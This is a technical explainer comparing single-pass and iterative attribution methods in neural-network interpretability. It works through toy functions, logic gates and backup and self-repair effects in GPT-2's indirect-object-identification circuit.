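# Single-pass and iterative attribution in neural network interpretability

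## What attribution scores are and what it means to repeat them

Attribution means scoring each feature of a neural network's input, or each internal part of the network, by how much it contributed to a chosen output. A doctor can use these scores to see which region of a scan led to a software diagnosis, and a researcher can use them to find which internal parts of a language model supplied a particular word. Most attribution methods produce all their scores in one round, on the network as it normally runs. Others use the first scores to remove something, or to step back to an earlier stage of the computation, and then score again, sometimes many times. The two approaches can give quite different accounts of the same network.

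### The output, the parts and the reference value

*Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines an attribution for a network with N input features as a list of N contributions to the value of one output neuron, usually the one for the correct class. In language models, researchers often explain the difference between two logits instead. The model computes a logit, which is a number, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a higher logit makes that token more likely to come next. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* uses the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the language model GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI) and recurs throughout the literature. The output to explain is the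 logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Parts of the model that favour names over other words raise both logits about equally, so their effect largely cancels in the difference.

The parts to score can be pixels, tokens or components inside the network. Finer divisions produce more parts to score. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in the language model Chinchilla 70B, counting each neuron separately at each token position.

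Every score also needs something to compare with. When people blame an event on a cause, they at least implicitly consider what would have happened without it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applies this idea to networks with an explicit baseline. The baseline can be an all-black image for an image classifier, or a vector of zeros in place of each word for a text model. An internal component has no obvious "absent" value, so researchers use zero, the component's average over a dataset, or its value on a different prompt. A different baseline can change the scores dramatically, according to *Week 7*, a set of university course notes on attribution from Bau Lab.

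### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Researchers in this area usually picture a transformer as described in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token has a vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position and runs through all the layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which operate in parallel and bring in information from the current and earlier positions. They are followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. Heads and MLPs take their input from the stream and add their output back to it. After the last layer, a matrix converts the final position's vector into logits. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads.

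Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so the logits are a sum with one term per component. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) writes out this decomposition in full. A component's term alone does not give its importance, because later heads compute their terms from a stream that already contains the earlier heads' outputs. Removing an early head therefore changes what the later ones add.

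Normalisation can also make the importance of one component depend on whether another is still in place. A transformer rescales the stream before each attention and MLP step, and *VISIT* (2023) describes GPT-2 as doing so once more just before the conversion to logits. Removing one large contribution therefore changes the scale of everything that remains.

### Four ways to compute a score

Ablation is the most direct way to compute attribution scores. The researcher replaces a component's output with zero or with its average over a dataset, runs the network again and measures how much the chosen output changes. Scoring N components takes N runs, plus one run of the unaltered network for comparison. The researcher can ablate inputs in the same way, by covering part of an image with a grey patch or masking one token at a time.

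Activation patching replaces the component's activation (the values it computes) with those from a run on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in":

1. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one activation with the saved value.
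3. Measure how far the logits have shifted from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every other activation of interest.

Ablating the same component would also disturb whatever it contributes to recognising English or a statement about a place. Patching holds those contributions constant because the two prompts share them. It can be done in two directions. Noising puts values from a corrupted prompt into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Each patch takes one forward run in either direction, so testing N components takes N runs, plus the run that supplies the saved values.

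At billions of components that is out of reach, and attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. Write a for a component's activation and L for the output under study. For noising, the estimated effect of the patch is

(a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂L/∂a, with the gradient taken on the clean run.

The gradient ∂L/∂a gives the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in the activation. Multiplying each entry of the gradient by the change the patch would make to that entry of the activation, then summing the products, gives a linear estimate of the patch's effect on the output. One backward pass yields the gradients for every component, so computing all the scores takes two forward runs and one backward run. Nanda estimates that this reduces computation about 30,000-fold for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger version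 of the same model. The linear estimate ignores curvature, and the resulting errors can be large, as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out.

A one-variable example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how a gradient taken at a single point can fail. Let f(x) equal x up to x = 1 and stay at 1 from there on, and compare the input x = 2 with the baseline x = 0. The output has risen from 0 to 1, and x is the only thing that changed. Yet the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero and so is the score. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline x′ to the input x:

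(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output and i is the index of one input feature. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores of all the features add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations.

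### When a method counts as iterative

A method is single-pass if it measures every score against the same intact network, however many runs that takes. For example, ablating GPT-2 small's 144 heads one at a time takes 144 altered runs, but it is single-pass because the researcher restores each head before removing the next. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, call such numbers intact-state scores and define them as depending only on what a researcher can learn about one component in the original model: its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone.

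Integrated gradients is also single-pass. It evaluates the network at many blends of input and baseline, but the path is fixed before any gradient is computed, and no part of the network is removed along the way. A method can also use its first scores to decide what to measure next without being iterative. For example, Kramár and colleagues recommend running attribution patching on every component and then checking the top-ranked ones with exact patches. The second stage corrects scores from the first, but both stages measure the same intact model.

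Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added, fit neither category neatly. They measure each feature's effect while others are absent, but which features are absent doesn't depend on the scores.

A method is iterative when the first round's result changes what the second round scores. The simplest version ablates the set S of important components found in the first round, then scores the remaining components again. In the notation of Gong and colleagues, z₀ is the intact model's logits, and z with any other subscript is the logits after ablating the components listed in the subscript. The ordinary effect of a component u is then z₀ − z_u, and its conditional effect, with S already ablated, is z_S − z_{S and u}. Their method ranks components by how much larger the size of the conditional effect is than that of the ordinary effect. It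 needs two runs per candidate plus two shared reference runs, roughly double the compute of single-pass ablation.

Greedy pruning searches by removing parts of a network one at a time. Its best-known form is ACDC, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed to find circuits, the subsets of components and connections that carry out a particular behaviour. The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each connection it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt and measures how much further the model's predictions drift from those of the full network. If the extra drift falls below a set threshold, the connection stays cut. The algorithm tests each later connection with the earlier cuts still in place, so the order of testing can affect the result, and in one of their cases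 it did. Pruning can also use single-pass attribution. An older method that Conmy and colleagues use for comparison ranks all the heads once, keeps the top k and discards the rest.

Recursive tracing repeats attribution with a new target each time, without changing the network. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) applies it to long conversations between users and tool-using assistants. The program scores earlier turns for their influence on a passage in the final reply and selects the top three. If a selected turn came from the assistant, it becomes the new target, and the program scores what preceded it. A branch ends at a turn from outside the model, such as a user's message, or at a depth of eight. With the depth set to one, the procedure is ordinary single-pass attribution. A related method, in *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), needs less computation and scores only once. It calculates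 indirect influences by summing over all the paths through a single table of direct scores between pairs of tokens.

Learned masks are a borderline case between single-pass and iterative attribution. A mask gives each component a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 substitutes its value from another prompt, and anything between mixes the two. An optimiser adjusts the weights, often over thousands of steps, until the network keeps its behaviour with as few components as possible left unchanged. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that draws a budget k at random at each step and makes the weights add up to k. All components start with equal scores, so at the first step each of N components has weight k/N. The paper proves that the gradient at this point is, apart from a centring of the scores, the same gradient-times-difference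 product as in attribution patching, computed on the network with every component mixed at weight k/N. Averaged over the random draws of k, one step of plain gradient descent gives integrated gradients. A mask trained for only one step is therefore a single-pass method. From the second step on, the weights differ between components, so each new gradient comes from a network that the earlier scores have already partly altered, although no component is removed outright.

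A method's name doesn't tell you whether it is single-pass or iterative. Iterated Integrated Attributions, a method for image classifiers from *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2023), is iterated only in the sense of an iterated integral in calculus. Like integrated gradients, it blends the input with a baseline, but for each blend it also scales the last layer's activation or attention maps up from a reference level. Ten steps for each gives 100 combinations, and a triple version that adds the second-to-last layer gives 1,000. Keeping only the first integral and using plain gradients gives integrated gradients exactly. The method is single-pass by the definition above because it removes nothing and no score affects which combination comes next.

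### The two claims in dispute

Advocates of iteration claim that a single round of attribution misses some of the network's computation. Gong and colleagues point to backup components, which do little in the intact network but take over when another component fails. Tang and colleagues point to original sources whose content reached the answer only through a later summary. A single round gives credit to the summary without tracing it back to those sources.

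The opposing claim is that further rounds create some of the effects they measure. Sundararajan and colleagues raised a similar concern about inputs in 2017. A classifier's score may drop on an altered image simply because the training data contained nothing like it. Heimersheim and Nanda make a related point that ablating internal components tends to push a model further from its normal range of activity than patching them does. A second round of ablation starts from a network that the first round has already disturbed, so a component that becomes important only then may be part of how the network responds to damage rather than how it normally produces the answer.

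Both claims can be true of the same experiment. The conditional effect of a backup component is a valid measurement of the damaged network, and the disagreement is partly about whether an explanation of the intact network should include that effect. Recursive tracing largely avoids this problem because it doesn't damage the network, but an error in an early round can cause every later round to trace the wrong source.

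## What a single pass can and cannot detect in principle

A reader can work out every score and every removal by hand for a function of two or three variables. Such functions show where one round of scoring fails. They also show that a second round is only one of several remedies, and sometimes not the best.

### Redundant components and the choice of reference

Suppose two components, a and b, feed an output that cannot rise above 1:

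y = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates saturation with a network that computes this function. The sum is 2, well above the ceiling, so a tiny change in either component leaves y at 1 and both gradients are zero. Ablating either a or b alone, by setting it to 0, also leaves y at 1, because the other is enough to reach the ceiling. Both methods therefore give each component a score of zero, although setting both to 0 takes y from 1 to 0.

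A second round finds the missing effect. If a stays at 0 while b is tested again, y drops from 1 to 0, so b's conditional effect is 1.

Integrated gradients finds it in one round, given the baseline (0, 0). At a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input, the sum a + b is 2α. The gradient for each component is 1 until α reaches ½ and 0 after that, so it averages ½. Each component changes by 1 along the path, so each scores ½, and the two scores add up to the whole change in y. The equal split follows from a theorem of Sundararajan and colleagues. Among methods that add up gradients along a fixed path, integrated gradients is the only one that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines.

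Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT gets the same scores in a single backward pass. It replaces each gradient with a ratio of two changes, both measured from a reference input. Here y rises by 1 and the sum by 2, so the ratio is ½ and each component again gets 0.5.

Both remedies depend on the choice of baseline. With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), y is already 1, so the whole path lies on the flat part of the function and both scores are zero. Ablation that substitutes dataset averages can fail in the same way. If a and b each average 0.5, even replacing both at once leaves y unchanged.

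A zero gradient and a zero ablation effect are separate failures, and redundancy causes the second. The gradient can be zero or close to it even with only one feature, as in the earlier one-variable example or the curve 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1 in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). Ablating that feature still recovers the whole change in the output because no other feature can compensate for its removal.

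Integrated gradients can fail even with a sensible baseline. *IG2* (2024) considers y = max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at the input (3, 3). Starting from (0, 0), x₁ is larger than x₂ − 1 along the whole straight path, so x₁ gets all 3 points and x₂ gets none. But if x₁ drops to 0, y falls only to 2 because of x₂. The paper's method gives x₂ a nonzero score by moving the baseline to (0, 1) and following a different path, which it builds step by step from gradients. Moving the baseline alone would not be enough, since x₁ is still the larger term along the straight line from (0, 1).

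### A backup that the intact state hides

In the next example one component writes only what another fails to write:

y = a + b + n, with b = 1 − a, n always 0, and a = 1.

Component b is a backup for a, and n does nothing at all. In the intact state the two look identical:

| Measurement | b | n |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0 | 0 |
| Derivative of y | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of setting it to 0, with a present | 0 | 0 |
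| Effect of setting it to 0, with a removed | 1 | 0 |

Removing a makes b rise to 1, which keeps y at 1. Ablating b changes y only after a has been removed. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero cannot detect this effect, because b is already at its baseline.

In the terms philosophers of causation use, the two components in min(1, a + b) overdetermine the output, because each is sufficient alone. In the backup example, a preempts b by acting first and leaving b nothing to do. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) applies both terms to neural networks and argues that redundancy is common there, partly on the evidence that engineers can prune trained models without much loss of performance. Single ablation is the lawyer's "but-for" test, which asks whether the result would have occurred without the cause, and overdetermining causes fail it. *On Preemption and Overdetermination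 in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes how a definition by Halpern and Pearl improves on that test by considering partial interventions, which change some variables and leave others undisturbed. Scoring b with a already removed is a similar test.

Gong and colleagues turn the backup example into a general result. They prove that there exist a model, a set S of primary components and two further components, b and n, with these properties:

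- b and n have the same activation, the same derivative and the same single-ablation effect in the intact model.
- Once S is gone, ablating b changes the output and ablating n does not.

Any score computed from those three intact-state quantities must give b and n the same number, however cleverly it combines them. The construction in the proof uses a gate. Along one direction in the logits, the model's output is

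q + (1 − q) · b,

where q is 1 while S is in place and 0 after its removal. Both b and n have activation 1, but n does not enter the formula. While q is 1 the factor (1 − q) shuts b out, so its derivative and its ablation effect are both zero. A backup can thus be dormant in two ways: it may output nothing, or it may output something that the rest of the network ignores.

The result proves that such a blind spot can exist, but not how often trained networks have one. It also requires perfect dormancy, but real compensation is usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier measurement in which later components compensated for about 70% of a lost contribution, which leaves about 30% of the original component's effect visible to ordinary ablation.

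The proof also uses a single input. If a dataset includes prompts on which a is 0, then b is active there in the intact network, and comparing activations across prompts would distinguish b from n. Varying the input can therefore partly replace a second round, provided the primary component is sometimes inactive without intervention.

Finally, the result applies only to scores taken with S in place. If integrated gradients raises q and b together from 0 to 1, the slope for b at fraction α is 1 − α, which averages ½. The method then gives b a score of 0.5 and n a score of 0 in one round. This works because the primary signal is partly missing along most of the path.

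### What the conditional effect adds up

Interactions explain why a component's effect changes when others are missing. Let δ_M be the change in the output from ablating a set M all at once. For two components u and v, the interaction is what remains of the joint effect after subtracting the separate ones:

I_{u,v} = δ_{u,v} − δ_u − δ_v.

In min(1, a + b) the joint effect is 1 and both separate effects are 0, so the interaction is 1 and accounts for the whole joint effect. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give an everyday example. A program that detects French will still recognise a long French sentence after someone swaps any one word for an English one, but not after someone swaps them all. They warn anyone who scores one part at a time, "If you aren't measuring interactions, notice that you are assuming they are 0!"

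Larger sets need a general formula, known as the Möbius transform:

I_T = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) δ_A, summed over all subsets A of T.

For three components, the formula takes the joint effect of all three, subtracts the joint effect of each pair and adds back each single effect. The alternating signs prevent double counting, so I_T contains only the part of the joint effect that no smaller group accounts for. Inverting the formula gives the joint effect of any set as the sum of the interactions of all its non-empty subsets, where the interaction of a single component is its ordinary effect.

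Gong and colleagues apply this to the conditional effect of a component u after the removal of S. That effect is the joint effect of S and u together, minus the joint effect of S. Expanding both as sums of interactions, every term that does not involve u appears in both and cancels. What remains is

conditional effect of u = Σ I_{R and u}, summed over all subsets R of S.

The empty subset contributes u's ordinary effect, single members of S contribute the pairwise interactions, and larger subsets contribute the higher-order interactions. The change in u's effect is therefore exactly the sum of all its interactions with S. This holds even if the network is nonlinear and has interactions beyond pairs.

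A third redundant component shows why the higher terms matter. Let y = min(1, a + b + c) with all three equal to 1. Removing any one or two components changes nothing, so every single effect and every pairwise interaction is zero. The three-way interaction is 1. Removing a and then scoring b and c separately still finds nothing, because removing c has an effect only after both a and b are removed. A second round detects interactions with the set already removed, but it misses the backup if that set is too small.

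The result is also a sum, so positive and negative interactions can cancel within it. But with S removed, computing the whole sum takes only one extra run per candidate. Separating its terms would mean testing each candidate alongside every subset of S, and a set of 20 components has more than a million subsets.

To rank candidates, Gong and colleagues need a single number for the size of a change in the logits. They weight each token's change by the probability that the intact model gives that token, and they subtract any shift common to all tokens, because such a shift does not affect the model's predictions. If E is that size and Δ is the sum of interactions between u and S, the score is

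E(δ_u + Δ) − E(δ_u).

For a perfectly dormant backup, δ_u is zero and the score is the size of Δ. For a component that depends on S, the score can be negative. For example, in y = a · b with both equal to 1, ablating b alone lowers y by 1, but ablating b after a has been removed has no effect. The score therefore misses components that mattered only in combination with the removed ones.

### Noising and denoising measure different quantities

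Activation patching offers another way to score a component while the rest of the network is in a different state, because that rest can run on either of two prompts. Write Y(rest, component) for the output, with 1 for values from the clean prompt and 0 for values from the corrupted one. Then

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0),

denoising effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0).

Both swap the same component's values, but the surroundings are clean in one case and corrupted in the other. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that denoising gives the pure indirect effect, a term from the statistical study of causal pathways. It is the change that passes through the component while everything that bypasses it keeps its corrupted value. Noising gives the same quantity plus an interaction term:

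interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0).

A component's noising effect equals its denoising effect plus the interaction between the component and its bypass. In a transformer, the bypass is the residual stream, and for an attention head it consists of the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. The interaction arises when later layers combine the component's output with the bypass nonlinearly.

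Its size has a geometric bound. Let δ_M be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, δ_B the same difference for the bypass, and Ψ the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the final output. The four runs sit at the corners of a parallelogram with sides δ_M and δ_B. The noising effect is the change in Ψ along one side, and the denoising effect is the change along the opposite side. They differ only if the slope of Ψ along δ_M changes as one moves in the direction of δ_B, which is what second derivatives measure. Averaging the matrix of second derivatives over the parallelogram gives H̄, and

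interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (greatest curvature of Ψ anywhere in the parallelogram).

The interaction is zero if changing the prompt leaves either the component or its bypass unchanged. It is also zero if the effects of moving the two are additive, as they are when Ψ is affine (linear plus a constant). Both conditions hold even without smoothness, but the bound requires a smooth function, which excludes functions with a sharp corner such as min(1, a + b).

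The choice of corrupted prompt therefore strongly affects how much a single pass misses. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by noising and by denoising and measured the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. On a grammar task whose paired prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the correlation was 0.996. On indirect object identification, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it replaced all the names with unrelated ones. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15. Similar prompts make the two methods agree, but they can hide components that handle what the prompts have in common.

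Some networks have almost no interactions for a single pass to miss. The same researchers examined 129 small transformers that the Tracr compiler had built from written programs. In 99 of them, the interaction was effectively zero for every component and every pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable in a separate part of the residual stream, so effects mostly add up. Researchers often test methods on such models because the correct circuit is known in advance, but success on them is little evidence that a method can handle interactions.

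### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference between the two directions of patching with logic gates. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, extend the idea to three gates, each with several sender components feeding one receiver:

- In an AND gate, the receiver is active only if all the senders are.
- In an OR gate, one active sender is enough.
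- In an ADDER gate, the senders contribute independently and the receiver adds them up.

Each gate consists of two attention heads and a simple activation function. The table below gives the results for two senders, a and b, which both equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The gates are symmetric, so b has the same scores as a.

| Gate | Receiver's value | Noising a | Denoising a | Interaction |
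|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | min(1, a + b) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | a + b | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The OR gate is the saturated function from before. Noising replaces a with 0 while b is still 1, so the receiver stays on and a appears irrelevant. Denoising starts with both at 0, so restoring a alone switches the receiver on. In the AND gate, corrupting either sender switches the receiver off, but restoring only one of two corrupted senders leaves it off. Chen and colleagues conclude from this that both methods recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates.

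The interaction in the table has the opposite sign from the pairwise interaction I_{a,b} defined earlier. The patching version subtracts a's effect in corrupted surroundings from its effect in clean ones, and the ablation version subtracts in the other order. In the ablation version, redundancy therefore gives a positive interaction and dependence gives a negative one.

Trained networks show both patterns in milder form. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1517 to the year 15", where a sensible continuation is a number above 17. They measured the average logit of valid endings minus that of invalid ones. Numbering layers from 0, ablating the MLP in layer 1 lowered this measure by 0.374, and ablating the MLP in layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects,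 so each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other. For the MLPs in layers 0 and 2, the joint effect was 0.391 smaller than the sum, as one would expect if the later MLP relies on the earlier one.

Integrated gradients can also give one input all the credit for the output of an AND-like function. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero and the input (1, 3), where the method assigns the whole output to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller value along the path. Shapley values give each input ½, and Sundararajan and colleagues regard the choice between the two answers as somewhat subjective. Single ablation registers both inputs, since setting either to 0 reduces the output to 0. DeepLIFT's basic rule also gives everything to the smaller input, so Shrikumar and colleagues added a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately.

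What counts as a missing component also depends on the purpose of the circuit. Suppose an AND gate with senders A₁ and A₂ and an OR gate with senders A₃ and A₄ both feed an adder. To reproduce the output, a circuit needs A₁, A₂ and either A₃ or A₄. Chen and colleagues test completeness by deleting the circuit from the network and checking whether this destroys the behaviour. To pass that test, the circuit needs A₃, A₄ and either A₁ or A₂. The smallest faithful circuit therefore leaves out part of every OR gate, and adding that part back would not improve the circuit's score in a search that rewards faithfulness and small size.

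### Whether repetition is necessary

Denoising recovers an OR gate in one round, so redundancy alone does not require repeated rounds. The gate in the proof by Gong and colleagues, q + (1 − q) · b, is an OR gate when q and b are 0 or 1. If a corrupted prompt turns both off, restoring b alone brings back the full output, while restoring n does nothing. This is consistent with their result, because denoising measures b when the primary signal is already off. Chen and colleagues therefore propose running both noising and denoising and combining the results, which increases the compute by only a constant factor.

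Their proofs assume a single gate whose receiver feeds the output directly. With nested gates, noising and denoising can both miss the same inputs. Take y = (a OR b) AND c, with all three inputs equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Noising finds c but neither a nor b, because corrupting one of them leaves the other to keep (a OR b) at 1. Denoising finds none of the three, because restoring any one input still leaves either c or (a OR b) at 0.

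Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives different scores on this function depending on how the network computes it. If the network computes the AND as max(0, (a OR b) + c − 1), with the OR as min(1, a + b), then a and b score 1/6 each and c scores 2/3. If it computes the AND as the smaller of the two values, c scores 1 and a and b score 0. Both versions give the same output when every input is 0 or 1, so the scores differ only because of how the network behaves between those values.

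A second round that uses the first result finds the missing components. Noising has already identified c. If c is kept restored in the corrupted run, denoising either a or b raises y from 0 to 1. Removing c would not help, because y would already be 0 and no further removal could lower it. Recursive tracing also works. It takes the intermediate value (a OR b) as the new target, and denoising with respect to that target finds both senders without damaging the network. Both methods support repeating attribution after restoring a component or changing the target, but not after removing the top scorer.

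Repetition by removal needs a first component to remove, and the first round of scores may not identify one. In min(1, a + b), single ablation gives both components a score of zero, so the scores provide no reason to remove either. In the backup example, ablating a also changes nothing, because b immediately takes over. Gong and colleagues avoid this problem by having the analyst supply the primary set. Other evidence can also suggest the primary set, such as the size of each component's direct term in the output sum, which is 1 for a and 0 for b and n.

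Greedy pruning does not need a starting set, but it finds only one of an OR gate's two senders. If the search tests a first, noising a leaves y at 1, so the search removes a permanently. Noising b as well then lowers y to 0, so the search keeps b. If it tested b first, it would keep a instead. Either circuit reproduces the output, but neither includes both of the network's routes to it. For an OR gate, greedy noising therefore does better than single-pass noising, which finds no sender, and worse than single-pass denoising, which finds both. Chen and colleagues derive the same result for AND gates with noising and denoising swapped, so greedy denoising keeps only one sender.

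When effects are additive, every interaction is zero and each conditional effect equals the ordinary one, so a second round takes extra computation but produces the same scores. Transformers are not additive in general, but the interaction may still be small enough to ignore for a particular component and a pair of similar prompts.

Only a search over all combinations of components is guaranteed to catch every interaction, and no one can run it on a real model. GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples, and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets in total. Vaidyanathan and colleagues accept that exact methods are infeasible for current models and recommend measuring interactions as a warning sign instead of trying to eliminate them.

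MacLeod and colleagues suggest a check that takes less computation when a researcher already suspects that the components in a set do the same job. The researcher ablates them all together and compares the result with the sum of their separate effects. For min(1, a + b), the joint effect is 1 and the sum is 0, so one extra run exposes the redundancy. A mismatch does not show which members of a larger set interact. If the two values match, the components may not interact, or their interactions may cancel out.

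## Removal experiments on a known circuit in GPT-2

The best-known example of parts that one round of scoring misses comes from GPT-2 small. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) mapped the attention heads that perform indirect object identification. When they removed the most important heads as a check, the model performed the task almost as well as before.

### The circuit and its backups

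Wang and colleagues generated prompts like the earlier one about John and Mary by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time. The average difference between the two logits was 3.56.

The circuit solves the task much as a person could, by listing the names, crossing out any that occurs twice and giving the one that is left. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before, and the induction heads rely on previous-token heads to do this. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry the information to the end of the prompt, where it steers attention away from "John". Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The three name-movers are 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, counting from 0.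 Two negative name-movers, 10.7 and 11.10, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

Wang and colleagues found these heads by tracing backwards from the logits with a technique they call path patching. It replaces one head's contribution to a chosen receiver with values from another prompt and holds every other attention head at its original output. When the receiver is the logits, this measures the head's direct effect, which reaches the output without passing through another attention head. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which also includes the resulting changes in later heads. The substitute values came from "ABC" prompts, which use the same template with three unrelated names. Because no name repeats, these prompts have no right answer.

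To check for copies they had missed, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name-movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over ABC prompts. The margin fell by only 5%. They then used path patching on the damaged model and found heads that had contributed little before. Both negative name-movers also pushed less strongly against the right name, and 10.7 now pushed towards it.

Wang and colleagues labelled eight of the newly important heads "backup name-movers". They chose heads that had a direct effect above 2% and did not belong to another group, a choice they call arbitrary. Only four of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) resemble name-movers in the intact model. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, 11.2 favours the repeated name, and 9.7 attends to that name's second occurrence and writes negatively.

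Faithfulness alone gave no reason to include the backups. The full circuit of 26 heads has a margin 0.46 below the whole model's, while a smaller circuit without backups or negative name-movers comes within 0.1. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test. For every subset K of the circuit, the circuit without K and the model without K should have similar margins. There are too many subsets to test, so they tried only some. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads produced small gaps between the two margins, but a greedy search that added heads to K one at a time found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. The circuit, which later researchers use as an answer key, is therefore incomplete by Wang and colleagues' own test.

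### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so could favour networks with spare capacity. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it.

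McGrath and colleagues used factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and ablated a whole attention layer by replacing its output with values from other prompts. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute substantially more to the top token, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLPs had been lowering that token's logit, and they now lowered it less. Ablating a layer should reduce the top token's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, because the removal may also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, they found that the reduction was smaller than the direct effect.

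Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from whole layers to single heads and from factual prompts to ordinary text, in seven models up to Llama-7B. Their measure is

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3, an effect called self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their own direct effect was largest. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's whole contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

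Part of the effect comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length. Removing a large contribution usually lowers S to a smaller value S′, which amplifies everything that remains:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit drops by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no later head or MLP has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this contribution averages about 30% of a head's direct effect. They consider this figure rough because they had to cap extreme ratios to get a usable average. How often S falls depends on the replacement value. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, S fell on 91% of the selected tokens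 when the replacement came from other text, on 99% when it was an average and on all of them when it was zero.

A second mechanism is called anti-erasure. Suppose one component raises a logit by x and a later one responds by lowering it by 0.7x. Ablating the first component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few neurons can account for much of this effect. When one head in Llama-7B was ablated, a single neuron among the final MLP's 11,008 compensated for at least 10% of the lost direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons responsible differ from prompt to prompt. GPT-2's negative name-movers weaken after the knockout, which fits the same pattern, with attention heads in place of neurons.

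Neither mechanism involves another component taking over the missing one's job. Rushing and Nanda offer a more speculative explanation for that case, the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, several heads can perform the same task, and the earliest one to read a signal that the task is pending performs it and marks it as done. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head responds to it. The earlier example with b = 1 − a has this arrangement.

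They are not very concerned about the effect on circuit discovery, because a few components matter far more than the rest, and even a large fractional underestimate usually leaves those components near the top of a ranking. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified.

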